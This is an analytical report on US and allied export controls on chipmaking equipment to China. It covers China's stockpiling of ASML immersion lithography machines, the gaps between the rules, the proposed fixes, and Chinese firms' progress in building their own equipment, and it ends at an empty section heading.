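Most of the machines are also needed for other chips. The 90 that China bought in 2024 went to many companies, including makers of memory and older logic chips, which also require immersion DUV. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). If SMIC moved a machine to 7 nm production, it would probably have to turn away other customers, though a government that cares enough about AI chips could accept that.

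Huawei also needs these wafers for its phones. CSIS reported a forecast that Huawei would sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC processors. If each processor measures 137 square millimetres and the yield is 70%, a wafer gives about 320 good processors, so 60 million phones would take almost 190,000 wafers. Adding 67,000 for AI chips brings the total to about 21,000 wafers a month, slightly more than Nikkei's figure for total output. Huawei may not have sold that many phones, but they could easily use a larger number of advanced wafers than its AI chips do. Beijing could shift some of these wafers to AI chips without buying any more machines.

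A 7 nm production line also needs enough etching, deposition and inspection machines, and engineers who can keep hundreds of steps within tolerance. A shortage of any of these leaves lithography machines idle, so a company cannot make 7 nm chips just by reassigning spare immersion machines.

### What a ban on new machines would change

Fedasiuk and Torres want a presumption of denial for advanced lithography exports to all of China. If their figures are even roughly right, the policy would barely reduce the number of AI chips Huawei can make in 2026 or 2027. China already has the machines to make those chips, and Huawei needs only a small share of them.

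The effect on China's expansion plans would be much larger. Nikkei's sources described a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and a plan to add another 500,000 by 2030. On the assumptions used above, the first goal would take nearly 120 immersion machines and the second nearly 600 more. China might meet the first by taking machines from older production lines, but the second would probably require hundreds of new ones, unless fabs got much more output from each machine or used older models for many of the layers.

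## Did the equipment controls come too late, and how did they leak?

The controls came too late to keep 7 nm production out of China, since SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in July 2022, three months before the first broad US rule. The controls could still have limited China's expansion, but Chinese companies bought an estimated 179 immersion DUV machines in 2024 and 2025, more than half of all they have received since 2012. About half of the 179 arrived in 2025, when ASML already needed a Dutch licence to sell China the model those companies were buying, so delay explains only part of the failure.

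### The gaps between the rules

The US rule of October 2022 did not control the immersion machines that ASML ships from the Netherlands and Nikon ships from Japan. In January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an informal agreement to restrict some of these machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute. They then introduced their rules one at a time.

| Date | Government | Effect on immersion machines |
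|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | US persons need a licence to support advanced Chinese fabs; no control on Dutch or Japanese machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for advanced equipment, including some for immersion lithography |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models |
| October 2023 | United States | Licences for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, but only for certain advanced fabs |
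| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools, with an exemption for shipments from Japan and the Netherlands |

In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over more of ASML's machines by dropping the *de minimis* allowance for some lithography systems, the South China Morning Post reported. Any American content then brought such a machine under US law. But the rule applied to only "a limited number of advanced production facilities", according to an ASML statement in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*. Other Chinese fabs could keep buying the NXT:1980i, which can make 7 nm chips.

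The American Enterprise Institute describes a two-year window for stockpiling that closed in September 2024. That is about right for the NXT:1980i, but the window was only 11 months for the NXT:2000i and newer models. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero once the Dutch rule applied.

The EUV controls came in time, because the Dutch government blocked exports in 2019, before ASML had shipped a machine to China. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that US officials now suspect one reached China anyway, which ASML says is impossible.

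### What China bought

Chinese companies began stockpiling as soon as they expected allied controls. Early in 2023, Che's *Tech war* quoted a supply-chain source who said a Beijing equipment firm had filled several large warehouses with materials and components, some of them not on any US control list. A buyer in Tokyo said Chinese customers were ordering more than their production plans required. Hard data was scarce then, and China's equipment imports had fallen sharply at the end of 2022.

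Shen (2023) reported that Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines reached $2.58 billion in the first seven months of 2023, more than the $2.36 billion ASML had projected for the whole year. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed the surge to a buying spree before the controls tightened.

| Year | Immersion machines bought by China | Share of ASML's immersion machines worldwide |
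|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15–20 | – |
| 2022 | 15–20 | 26% |
| 2023 | roughly 30–58 | 45% |
| 2024 | about 90 | 70% |
| 2025 | about 89 | about 68% |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), Chris McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, previously worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department.

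The shares for 2022 to 2024 are the most reliable numbers in the table. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, obtained the number of units ASML sold to China and divided it by the totals in the company's annual reports. The range for 2023 is based on the assumption that ASML's worldwide total that year fell between those of 2022 and 2024. It fits the committee's finding that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024.

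The 2025 figure is an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports it and notes that it cannot be confirmed from ASML's published accounts. The estimate is plausible because ASML shipped about 130 immersion machines worldwide that year, according to Tom's Hardware, and China accounted for 33% of its system sales, compared with the little over 25% the company had forecast.

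ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The AI boom has raised ASML's sales elsewhere, so this share does not measure how many machines China is buying. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects construction of new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

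The Centre for Technology & Statecraft puts total deliveries to China since 2012 at 343 immersion DUV machines, 270 of them NXT:1980i. Shilov (2026) reports in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* that those 270 can make 7 nm chips. It is unclear how many are still running. According to a headline in Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik*, the stockpile is enough for several years of expansion.

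If these figures are right, China had between 105 and 135 immersion machines at the end of 2022. Huawei's AI chips for 2026 need only about ten. A complete ban in October 2022 would still have left China with enough machines for those chips, but Chinese chipmakers would have had to divert the machines from memory or ordinary logic production. Because they have bought more since then, they can make the AI chips without cutting other production, and they have room to expand.

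Some toolmakers told the committee instead that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, so the companies filled Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This probably explains part of the rise, and it would mean that Chinese firms ordered some of the machines before the October 2022 rule. But a backlog that old is a poor explanation for 89 machines in 2025.

### What the Select Committee found

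The committee investigated for 11 months and published its findings in October 2025 as *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The five leading toolmakers, which together supply 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, gave it sales data for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. The committee also reviewed US export licence applications. It did not look for illegal sales and did not accuse any company of making them.

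The five toolmakers' sales to China came to $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. Each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers included five chipmakers now under US restrictions: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and three lesser-known firms, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn.

The most quoted finding is that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their combined revenue from firms that were already under US restrictions at the time of sale. The American companies' revenue from these firms fell by 56% over the same period.

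| Toolmaker | Sales in 2024 to firms already restricted |
|---|---|
| ASML | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together | $786 million |

The committee counted a firm as "restricted" if it was on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, or a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The Treasury and Pentagon lists do not stop anyone from selling machines, and American companies could sell to firms on the Entity List if they had a licence.

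ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted firms rose by at least $2.8 billion, while American companies' sales to those firms fell by about $1 billion, so the increase was too large to have come only from orders the Americans lost. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so most of its sales did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam, and probably took some of its added sales from them.

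McGuire overstates the shift in sales toward restricted firms. He told Congress that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's overall revenue from China grew by only 50% while their sales to restricted firms tripled. In the committee's report, the 50% is the growth in restricted firms' share of that revenue. If sales to restricted firms more than tripled and their share grew by half, total revenue from China must have at least doubled (3 ÷ 1.5). Most of the increase therefore came from China buying more equipment overall.

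### How the tools got through

#### Controls by named buyer

For the NXT:1980i and most tools that serve both old and new nodes, US rules depend on who is buying. Governments chose this approach to spare ordinary chip production and their own companies. Semiliterate's *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, written before the October 2022 rule, argued for controls, coordinated with allies, on selected tools and firms such as SMIC. It warned that American toolmakers would otherwise lose the Chinese income that pays for their research, or move production abroad. But it also cited a 2008 report by Congress's audit office that found controls aimed at particular users in China ineffective.

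Controls on named firms fail when a firm that BIS has not named gets a machine and a named firm then uses it. The named firm might buy the machine, rent it, or send its own engineers to operate it. Even a small leak matters because making AI chips takes so few machines. A ban that stopped 95% of the 179 machines China bought in 2024 and 2025 would still have let nine through, nearly enough to make all the AI chips that Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

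Naming a buyer did not always stop sales to it either. The committee obtained licensing records from two toolmakers for exports to SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 149 applications, denied 27, and returned or had not decided the rest. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely for older nodes, which BIS's 2020 policy for SMIC treated more leniently. But SMIC could still use the new tools for older nodes and move other machines to 7 nm work.

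#### Affiliates and neighbouring fabs

A company can also set up or work with a new firm faster than BIS can list it. BIS listed Pengxinwei (PXW), a chipmaker that works with Huawei, in December 2022. The Shenzhen city government agency that owns PXW also owns SwaySure and PST. BIS did not list those two until December 2024, by which time all five toolmakers were selling to them.

Lam's accounts suggest how much equipment can move through such a gap. Its sales to firms that were already restricted fell from about $1.3 billion in 2023 to about $0.4 billion in 2024, while its sales to firms that the US government restricted only later rose from about $0.4 billion to about $3.3 billion. (These amounts are calculated from the revenue shares that the committee published.) The committee suspects that the second group was buying on behalf of the first. The second group may also have been equipping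 its own fabs in 2024, so not all of these sales were necessarily diverted. Even the equipment that wasn't diverted went to companies that the US government soon restricted.

McGuire lists other firms that BIS had still not added to the Entity List in November 2025. Some are Huawei partner fabs across the street from fabs that are listed. He says GTX Semiconductor exists to get round the restrictions on its parent, the research centre ICRD. He also warned that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was developing a 7 nm process, and Hua Hong has reportedly since started 7 nm production.

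The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until January 2027, would help with subsidiaries. It would not have caught SwaySure or PST in 2023, because PXW did not own them and only shared an owner with them. The committee also points out that Chinese companies can cooperate without any ownership link.

#### Declared use

Chinese chipmakers can buy an NXT:1980i lithography machine for 28 nm production, and many do so honestly. The same machine can later make 7 nm chips if the fab exposes some layers several times. The fab doesn't have to move the machine to do this, and the seller may have had no reason to doubt the buyer.

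SMIC describes its new fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28 nm projects. McGuire says there is evidence that they are operating well below 28 nm, but he does not present it. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC has been expanding plants in Beijing to make 7 nm and 14 nm chips. The number of machines that have switched from older to advanced production is not public, and the committee says only that Chinese firms could be diverting them.

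The committee wants toolmakers to inspect the fabs they supply and to put location trackers in suitable machines. A tracker would reveal that a machine had moved across the street from one fab to another, but only an inspector or the machine's operating data could show a change in what it makes.

#### Foreign subsidiaries

Until December 2024, an American company could sometimes sell a tool to a listed Chinese fab through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore. The Entity List requires licences only for items subject to US jurisdiction, and a machine made abroad with little American content could fall outside it, even if the manufacturer had an American parent. McGuire says the Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment after learning that American and allied firms were using this route.

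The new rule closed the route for plants in Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. Sales to restricted fabs fell in the following three months, which McGuire takes as a sign that the rule worked. This is weak evidence, because the committee's figures for those months are for ASML and Tokyo Electron, which mostly ship from countries the rule exempts. The committee also warned that the companies might only have postponed their sales.

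#### Weaker allied rules

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of roughly the same advanced tools to all of China as the United States does, but they allow more at the most advanced fabs. American companies need a licence to send any tool to SMIC South, SMIC's main 7 nm site, while Dutch and Japanese companies need one only for certain tools. Dutch and Japanese companies can also still service machines there and sell parts to Chinese toolmakers.

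This matters more where Tokyo Electron or another foreign supplier offers a substitute than where only American companies make a good version of a tool. It also puts American companies at a disadvantage while the fab still gets the equipment it needs. In letters to both governments in October 2024, the committee's leaders warned that controls would lose their effect if each update took a year or more. The Dutch government had just taken 11 months to follow the US rule on the NXT:1980i.

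The September 2024 Dutch rule required a licence for the NXT:1980i for any buyer in China, but the government could still approve sales, and the figures for 2025 suggest that it approved many. If so, it already had the power to stop the largest flow of machines and mostly chose not to.

### Did the controls work anyway?

McGuire argues that the controls have widened the gap between Chinese chipmakers and the leaders despite these leaks. He says China was two generations of manufacturing technology behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel in 2019. By November 2025 it was three behind, or five behind at the newest node where it had plenty of capacity, and it could not make chips more advanced than 7 nm at scale. McGuire helped develop US policy in this field, so he is partly judging his own side's work, but others can check most of his claims.

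SMIC's progress since then mostly supports him on technology. Its newest process, N+3, appeared in a Huawei phone within weeks of his testimony. N+3's transistor density is only about a sixth of the way from that of TSMC's refined 7 nm process to that of TSMC's 5 nm process.

The gap has also grown when measured in years. SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips about four years after TSMC began mass-producing them. TSMC has made 5 nm chips in volume since 2020, and six years later SMIC has not matched their density. Khan's 2021 estimate that China was six years behind used a different measure, so it doesn't contradict this.

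It is harder to say which control caused the slowdown. McGuire himself says China cannot make 5 nm chips well without EUV, which the Dutch government blocked in 2019. SMIC then reached 7 nm before the broad controls of October 2022 and slowed down at the point where TSMC had started using EUV. The EUV block was the only lithography control imposed before China had any of the machines it covered. The slowdown is good evidence that this control worked, but weaker evidence that the later ones did. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines stockpiled before restrictions took effect. Because SMIC reached 7 nm before October 2022, that can only be true of machines it had before the rush of 2023 to 2025.

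The later controls may have done more to limit quantity. The committee found that SMIC's advanced logic capacity had grown only a little since 2020, even though China had plenty of lithography machines. One likely reason is that SMIC South cannot buy American tools for etching, deposition and inspection, and a production line needs all three kinds.

The stall in the number of chips China makes seems to be ending. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. The two estimates use different methods, and dies from TSMC complicate the figures for both years, but a large increase is likely. McGuire had expected China to make more 7 nm chips unless the United States tightened its controls. For comparison, American companies expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025.

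### The proposed repairs

#### Denying immersion machines to all of China

The committee, McGuire, the American Enterprise Institute, CNAS and the Centre for Technology & Statecraft all want to stop sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China. BIS and ASML would then no longer have to work out who a buyer really is or what it plans to make. This would close the leaks that depend on named buyers, affiliates and declared use, at least for new machines.

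Immersion machines also make most ordinary chips at 45 nm and below, including many for cars, phones and home electronics. Under a ban, Chinese fabs could keep making these chips on the machines they have but would struggle to add new production lines. China made 34% of the world's mature chips (28 nm and older) in 2023, and McGuire cites a projection of 47% for 2027. A ban would push some of that growth to other countries. McGuire sees this as an advantage because he fears China will dominate the market. Buyers of cheap chips would probably pay more until new fabs opened elsewhere.

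The roughly 90 machines ASML sold to China in 2024 were worth $5–7 billion, around half of its revenue there. In 2022, its chief executive said that if China could not expand, customers would build the fabs in other countries after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". China has since become ASML's main market for immersion machines, which makes that position harder to hold. CNAS concedes that allied toolmakers would bear the losses while American chipmakers and AI companies gained from weaker Chinese competition.

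This helps explain the Dutch government's resistance. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his government opposed the foreign reach of the MATCH Act, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). If the bill passes, the government plans both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would make China develop competing machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but @lithos_graphein (2026) makes a similar case in *Lithography War*. The author, who writes under a pseudonym and claims 30 years in lithography, sees no urgency and argues that Nikon still cannot get its immersion machines into advanced fabs, even though they are as good as ASML's. In the author's view, if ASML keeps selling some models to China, no Chinese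 newcomer will find customers, and the chips China can make today will gradually become obsolete.

This is a real drawback of a ban, but ASML's presence has not shut out Chinese rivals as completely as the argument requires. Tom's Hardware reports that three of China's largest chip companies are to be the first customers for a domestic immersion machine, while ASML is still selling in China. Beijing can tell chipmakers to buy Chinese machines even when they would prefer Dutch ones.

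#### Setting limits by what a tool can do

The American Enterprise Institute also proposes that BIS control lithography machines by measurable specifications, such as wavelength, numerical aperture and overlay. Overlay is how accurately a machine places one layer on top of another, which matters a lot when a fab builds a layer from several exposures. The aim is to restrict any machine that can make advanced chips, whatever the buyer says it is for, and leave less capable machines unrestricted. SemiAnalysis had similarly argued that a limit must be based on the features a fab needs to print at a given node.

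An overlay limit for immersion machines is hard to set. The NXT:2100i has an overlay of 1.5 nm, and the NXT:1980i, which makes up most of China's fleet, has an overlay of 2.5 nm. A limit of 2 nm would cover only the NXT:2100i. A limit of 3 nm would cover both, but it would also deny the NXT:1980i to legitimate 28 nm fabs, which would harm ordinary production almost as much as a full immersion ban.

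A limit also gives companies a reason to design products just below it, as Nvidia did with AI chips. Fabs can also improve machines after buying them. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have spent two years upgrading their installed machines through unofficial channels. BIS began to control some upgrade software in December 2024, but a threshold based only on a machine's capabilities when it ships would not cover later improvements.

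The American Enterprise Institute cites SMIC's test of making 7 nm chips on a machine designed for 28 nm ones, but this example does little to support its argument. The machine appears to be a prototype from the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng, so export controls on finished machines could not have kept it from SMIC.

#### Banning all tools for 300 mm wafers

The Select Committee's proposal, which McGuire supports, is the broadest. BIS would control every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the only size advanced fabs use. A toolmaker could not avoid the control by adjusting a specification, because a machine either takes a 300 mm wafer or does not. BIS would grant licences only if a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in large numbers.

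The rule would also cover etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement tools. Chinese chipmakers would then need domestic replacements for all of them at once, whereas now they can replace one kind at a time and keep importing the rest.

It would also damage ordinary chip production the most. Fabs use 300 mm wafers for most chips at about 90 nm and below, which includes technology more than 20 years old. China could not easily add capacity for the chips in cars, appliances and industrial machines. Most of the five toolmakers' $38 billion of Chinese sales would probably be at risk. The committee recognises the danger to global supply and suggests letting toolmakers keep servicing older production lines that pose no major security risk.

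A less drastic option, which the committee and McGuire also support, is to apply BIS's existing list of node-agnostic tools to all of China. The list includes older immersion machines and many etching, deposition and cleaning tools, but BIS now restricts them only for particular fabs.

| Proposal | New purchases it would stop | Effect on ordinary chips in China |
|---|---|---|
| Country-wide ban on immersion DUV | NXT:1980i and similar machines | Few new lines at 45 nm and below |
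| Limits by capability | Machines better than a set overlay or resolution | Small with a loose limit; close to a full immersion ban if it covers the NXT:1980i |
| Node-agnostic list for all of China | Immersion machines and many etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Harder to expand at many older nodes |
| All 300 mm tools | Every tool for the larger wafers | Almost no new lines at about 90 nm and below without Chinese tools |

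A ban on new machines alone would mainly slow the expansion of China's advanced chip production, because the machines already there can run for decades if someone maintains them. It would not make production "grind to a halt", as the committee claims would happen without the toolmakers' sales. The immersion ban looks like the best tradeoff of the four for slowing expansion, because it affects only two foreign suppliers, ASML and Nikon, and does less harm to ordinary chip production than the 300 mm rule. If China can soon make good immersion machines itself, the case for adding etching and deposition tools becomes stronger.

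## Which chipmaking equipment can China replace with its own?

Chinese companies can now supply much of the etching, deposition, polishing and cleaning equipment that fabs need at older nodes. They are weaker in ion implantation, photoresist coating, measurement and inspection. No Chinese immersion lithography machine is in volume production, although Chinese fabs have begun testing some. A fab with only Chinese machines therefore couldn't make chips more advanced than about 90 nm.

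### Prototypes, trials and volume production

Reports that China has "replaced" a foreign machine can refer to a prototype, a trial or a full replacement. A prototype, such as China's EUV machine, performs the machine's basic function but may never make a saleable chip. In a trial, a fab runs the machine on its own wafers and tells the toolmaker what goes wrong, as Chinese fabs are now doing with immersion machines. A Chinese machine has fully replaced a foreign one when a fab uses it every day to make customers' chips, at a yield and cost similar to the foreign machine's.

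Moving from prototype to volume production can take more than a decade. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that ASML had EUV machines from 2006 that could have been called "pre-commercial", but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019.

Market share is a poor guide to how well Chinese equipment works. According to TrendForce (2026), Beijing requires chipmakers that add capacity to buy more than half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers, and wants a 70% domestic share at mature nodes by 2027. Some fabs are therefore probably buying Chinese machines they would not otherwise have chosen.

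### How much Chinese fabs buy at home

McGuire put Chinese firms' share of China's chipmaking equipment market at 14% in 2023. CSIS calculated 9.6% for that year and cited a Bernstein estimate of 15%. These figures are now out of date, and estimates for 2025 are higher. The China Semiconductor Industry Association put the share at 35%, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The market research firm Yole Group estimates 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021, in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*.

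Yole's figures also show that foreign toolmakers' overall sales in China have grown. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* values the Chinese market at $30.0 billion in 2021 and $46.7 billion in 2025. Chinese toolmakers' sales at home would then have grown from $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion, and foreign toolmakers' sales from $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion. Each group took about half of the market's growth.

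World market shares provide a rough check on estimates of Chinese companies' share of their home market. CSET found that Chinese companies had 11% of the world market for dry etching machines in 2024 and 7% for deposition machines. If they sold almost everything at home, and Chinese fabs bought about 40% of the world's equipment, they had about 28% and 18% of the Chinese market. The etching figure is close to Yole's estimate of over 30% for 2025. The deposition share would have had to rise very sharply in one year, especially if the industry association is right that it passed 40%.

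The flash memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022, and it is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Foreign equipment is easier to replace in flash memory than in advanced logic, because flash makers increase storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which takes a lot of etching and deposition but less demanding lithography.

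### Cleaning, etching and deposition

Cleaning machines wash particles and chemical residue off the wafer between other steps. The main Chinese specialist is ACM Research, a US-listed company that operates mostly in Shanghai. It had revenue of $901 million in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese companies also held 35% of the world market for dry strippers, which remove leftover photoresist, in 2024, level with Japan. But the leading supplier is Mattson, an American company that the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016, so part of China's share comes from an acquisition.

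China's main suppliers of etching machines, AMEC and Naura, each had about 5% of the world market for dry etching in 2024, while American companies had 59%. AMEC's machines are clearly in volume use, however. By the end of June 2026, it had more than 8,800 process chambers, the compartments in which machines treat wafers, on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

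AMEC's etching machines also run on production lines for 5 nm chips, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). China has no fab that matches TSMC's 5 nm process, so at least some of these lines are probably abroad. An advanced fab uses many kinds of etching, and doing one of them well does not show that AMEC could supply machines for all of them. Naura began mass-producing 28 nm etching machines only recently, according to TrendForce.

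The Chinese company Naura increased its share of the world market for physical vapour deposition equipment from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024. This equipment coats wafers with metals and other materials. Over the same period, Piotech, another Chinese company, gained four percentage points of the market for chemical vapour deposition equipment, which grows films from reacting gases. Nearly all of that gain came in the last two years.

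Chinese companies' share of equipment for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, was still below 1%. SMIC's 7 nm process uses this technique to make the even films that multi-patterning needs, so the deposition machines it depends on most are the ones Chinese companies are least able to supply.

### Polishing, heat treatment and ion implantation

Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times during production and are less complex than most other chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers' share of the world market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to nearly 11% in 2023, CSET reports, almost entirely because of one company, Hwatsing. Hwatsing's 2024 annual report lists SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT as users of its machines.

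Heat treatment repairs damage to the silicon, activates added atoms and grows oxide films. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) lists it among the areas where Chinese suppliers have made inroads. Naura and Mattson make machines for it.

Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Yole puts Chinese makers' share of China's implanter purchases at only about 12% in 2025. Kingstone, in Shanghai, is one of the main Chinese makers.

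### Photoresist coating, measurement and inspection

A coating machine, or track, spreads photoresist on the wafer, bakes it and develops the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market in 2022. China's Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is working on 14 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A fab has to match the track closely to the lithography machine, so a new Chinese lithography machine also needs a compatible track.

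The photoresist itself is a bigger problem. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the resist for immersion lithography. One of them, Nata, passed a customer's tests in December 2020 but still had little volume by 2024.

Measurement and inspection machines check film thickness and alignment and find defects. A fab that is slow to find defects struggles to raise its yield, which is already SMIC's weak point. Yole estimates the domestic share at about 12%, while the industry association puts it at 25%. Chinese suppliers include Skyverse and Jingce, but fabs still import most of the best machines. An earlier CSET study found that China was seriously weak in almost every kind of equipment, above all in lithography, measurement and inspection. Chinese etching and deposition machines have since improved much more than those three kinds.

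SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close ties to Huawei, is trying to enter most of these markets at once. It showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025 and reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) by that September. No public evidence shows how well the machines work in a fab.

The table combines these assessments. Toolmakers rarely publish the most advanced node at which customers use their machines, so several entries are blank.

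| Machine | Chinese makers | Domestic share in 2025, Yole Group | Domestic share in 2025, industry association | Most advanced node reported | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | Over 30%, together with etching | – | – | Volume |
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | Over 30%, together with cleaning | Over 40% | 5 nm for some steps (2026) | Volume |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Over 30% | Over 40% | – | Volume; weak in atomic layer deposition |
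| Polishing | Hwatsing | Over 30% | – | – | Volume |
| Heat treatment | Naura, Mattson | – | – | – | Volume |
| Ion implantation | Kingstone | About 12% | – | – | Limited volume |
| Photoresist coating | Kingsemi | About 12% | – | 28 nm (2026) | Limited volume |
| Measurement and inspection | Skyverse, Jingce | About 12% | 25% | – | Limited volume |
| Lithography, all kinds | SMEE, AMIES | Under 5% | 18% | 90 nm at best (2025) | Volume mainly in packaging |
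| Immersion DUV | Aishengna | None in volume | None in volume | 28 nm, in trials (2026) | Trial |
| EUV | State project with Huawei | None | None | None | Prototype (2025) |

### SMEE's two decades of lithography

Lithography machines have moved to shorter wavelengths of light over time. The oldest type still relevant here is i-line, which uses 365 nm light, followed by krypton fluoride at 248 nm and argon fluoride at 193 nm. Immersion DUV machines also use argon fluoride light.

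SMEE was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, but i-line models are the only ones it has sold steadily. It earned about $50 million from a krypton fluoride machine in the early 2010s, then dropped it because customers were not interested. In 2011 it built a prototype argon fluoride machine for 90 nm chips. AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of that machine, while Tom's Hardware says it was in mass production by May 2025.

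Most of SMEE's successful machines are used in packaging, where patterns are much coarser. SMEE moved that business into a new company, AMIES, in 2025. Packaging and older equipment account for most of the 18% share in the industry association's figures, so we can infer very little from that share about advanced chips.

SMEE's immersion machine for 28 nm has been the subject of unconfirmed reports for years. In December 2023 a shareholder announced that the machine was ready, then quickly deleted the post. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that fabs were verifying it. A government contract from December 2025 is better evidence of what SMEE can deliver. It was for a krypton fluoride machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, six times the 2.5 nm of ASML's NXT:1980i.

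McGuire's estimate of about 90 nm for an all-Chinese fab therefore still holds for volume production, although his market share figure is out of date. That estimate may even be too optimistic. If the new immersion machines pass their trials, the limit could fall to 28 nm, but a 28 nm fab would still depend on Japanese photoresist.

### The new immersion machines

Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary founded in 2022, has moved faster than SMEE. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which resembles ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008. TrendForce relays a claim that three fabs had each received one, but its source is a YouTube channel.

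In July 2026 a source told Reuters that another company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun mass production of immersion machines with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders. The Information had reported a plan to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers.

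DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five DUV lithography machines. "Mass production" is a strong term for that output, given that ASML ships about 130 a year. Reuters' source expected Aishengna's machines to need more testing and considered them far from matching ASML's. Delays at suppliers, some of them Japanese, have limited production this year, so the target of 20 machines for 2027 is uncertain.

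The small numbers would matter less if the machines worked well. If Aishengna delivers all 25 by the end of 2027 and they run at a third of the speed of ASML's, they would process as many wafers as about eight ASML machines. Making Huawei's AI chips for 2026 takes only about ten ASML machines.

Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay, so it is unclear whether the machines are accurate enough for 7 nm chips. But even a mediocre machine could help SMIC, which could use it for 28 nm chips or for the coarser layers of 7 nm chips and keep its ASML machines for the finest layers.

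### The EUV prototype

By December 2025, China had a prototype EUV lithography machine that could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, completing it in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved in the project.

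The optics are the weakest part, because the Chinese team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. Chinese light sources are also less powerful. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. With a sixth of the light, each exposure would take about six times as long, other things being equal.

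The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Volume production would come later. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and commercial chips made with EUV followed 18 years later.

### When the machines could run in volume

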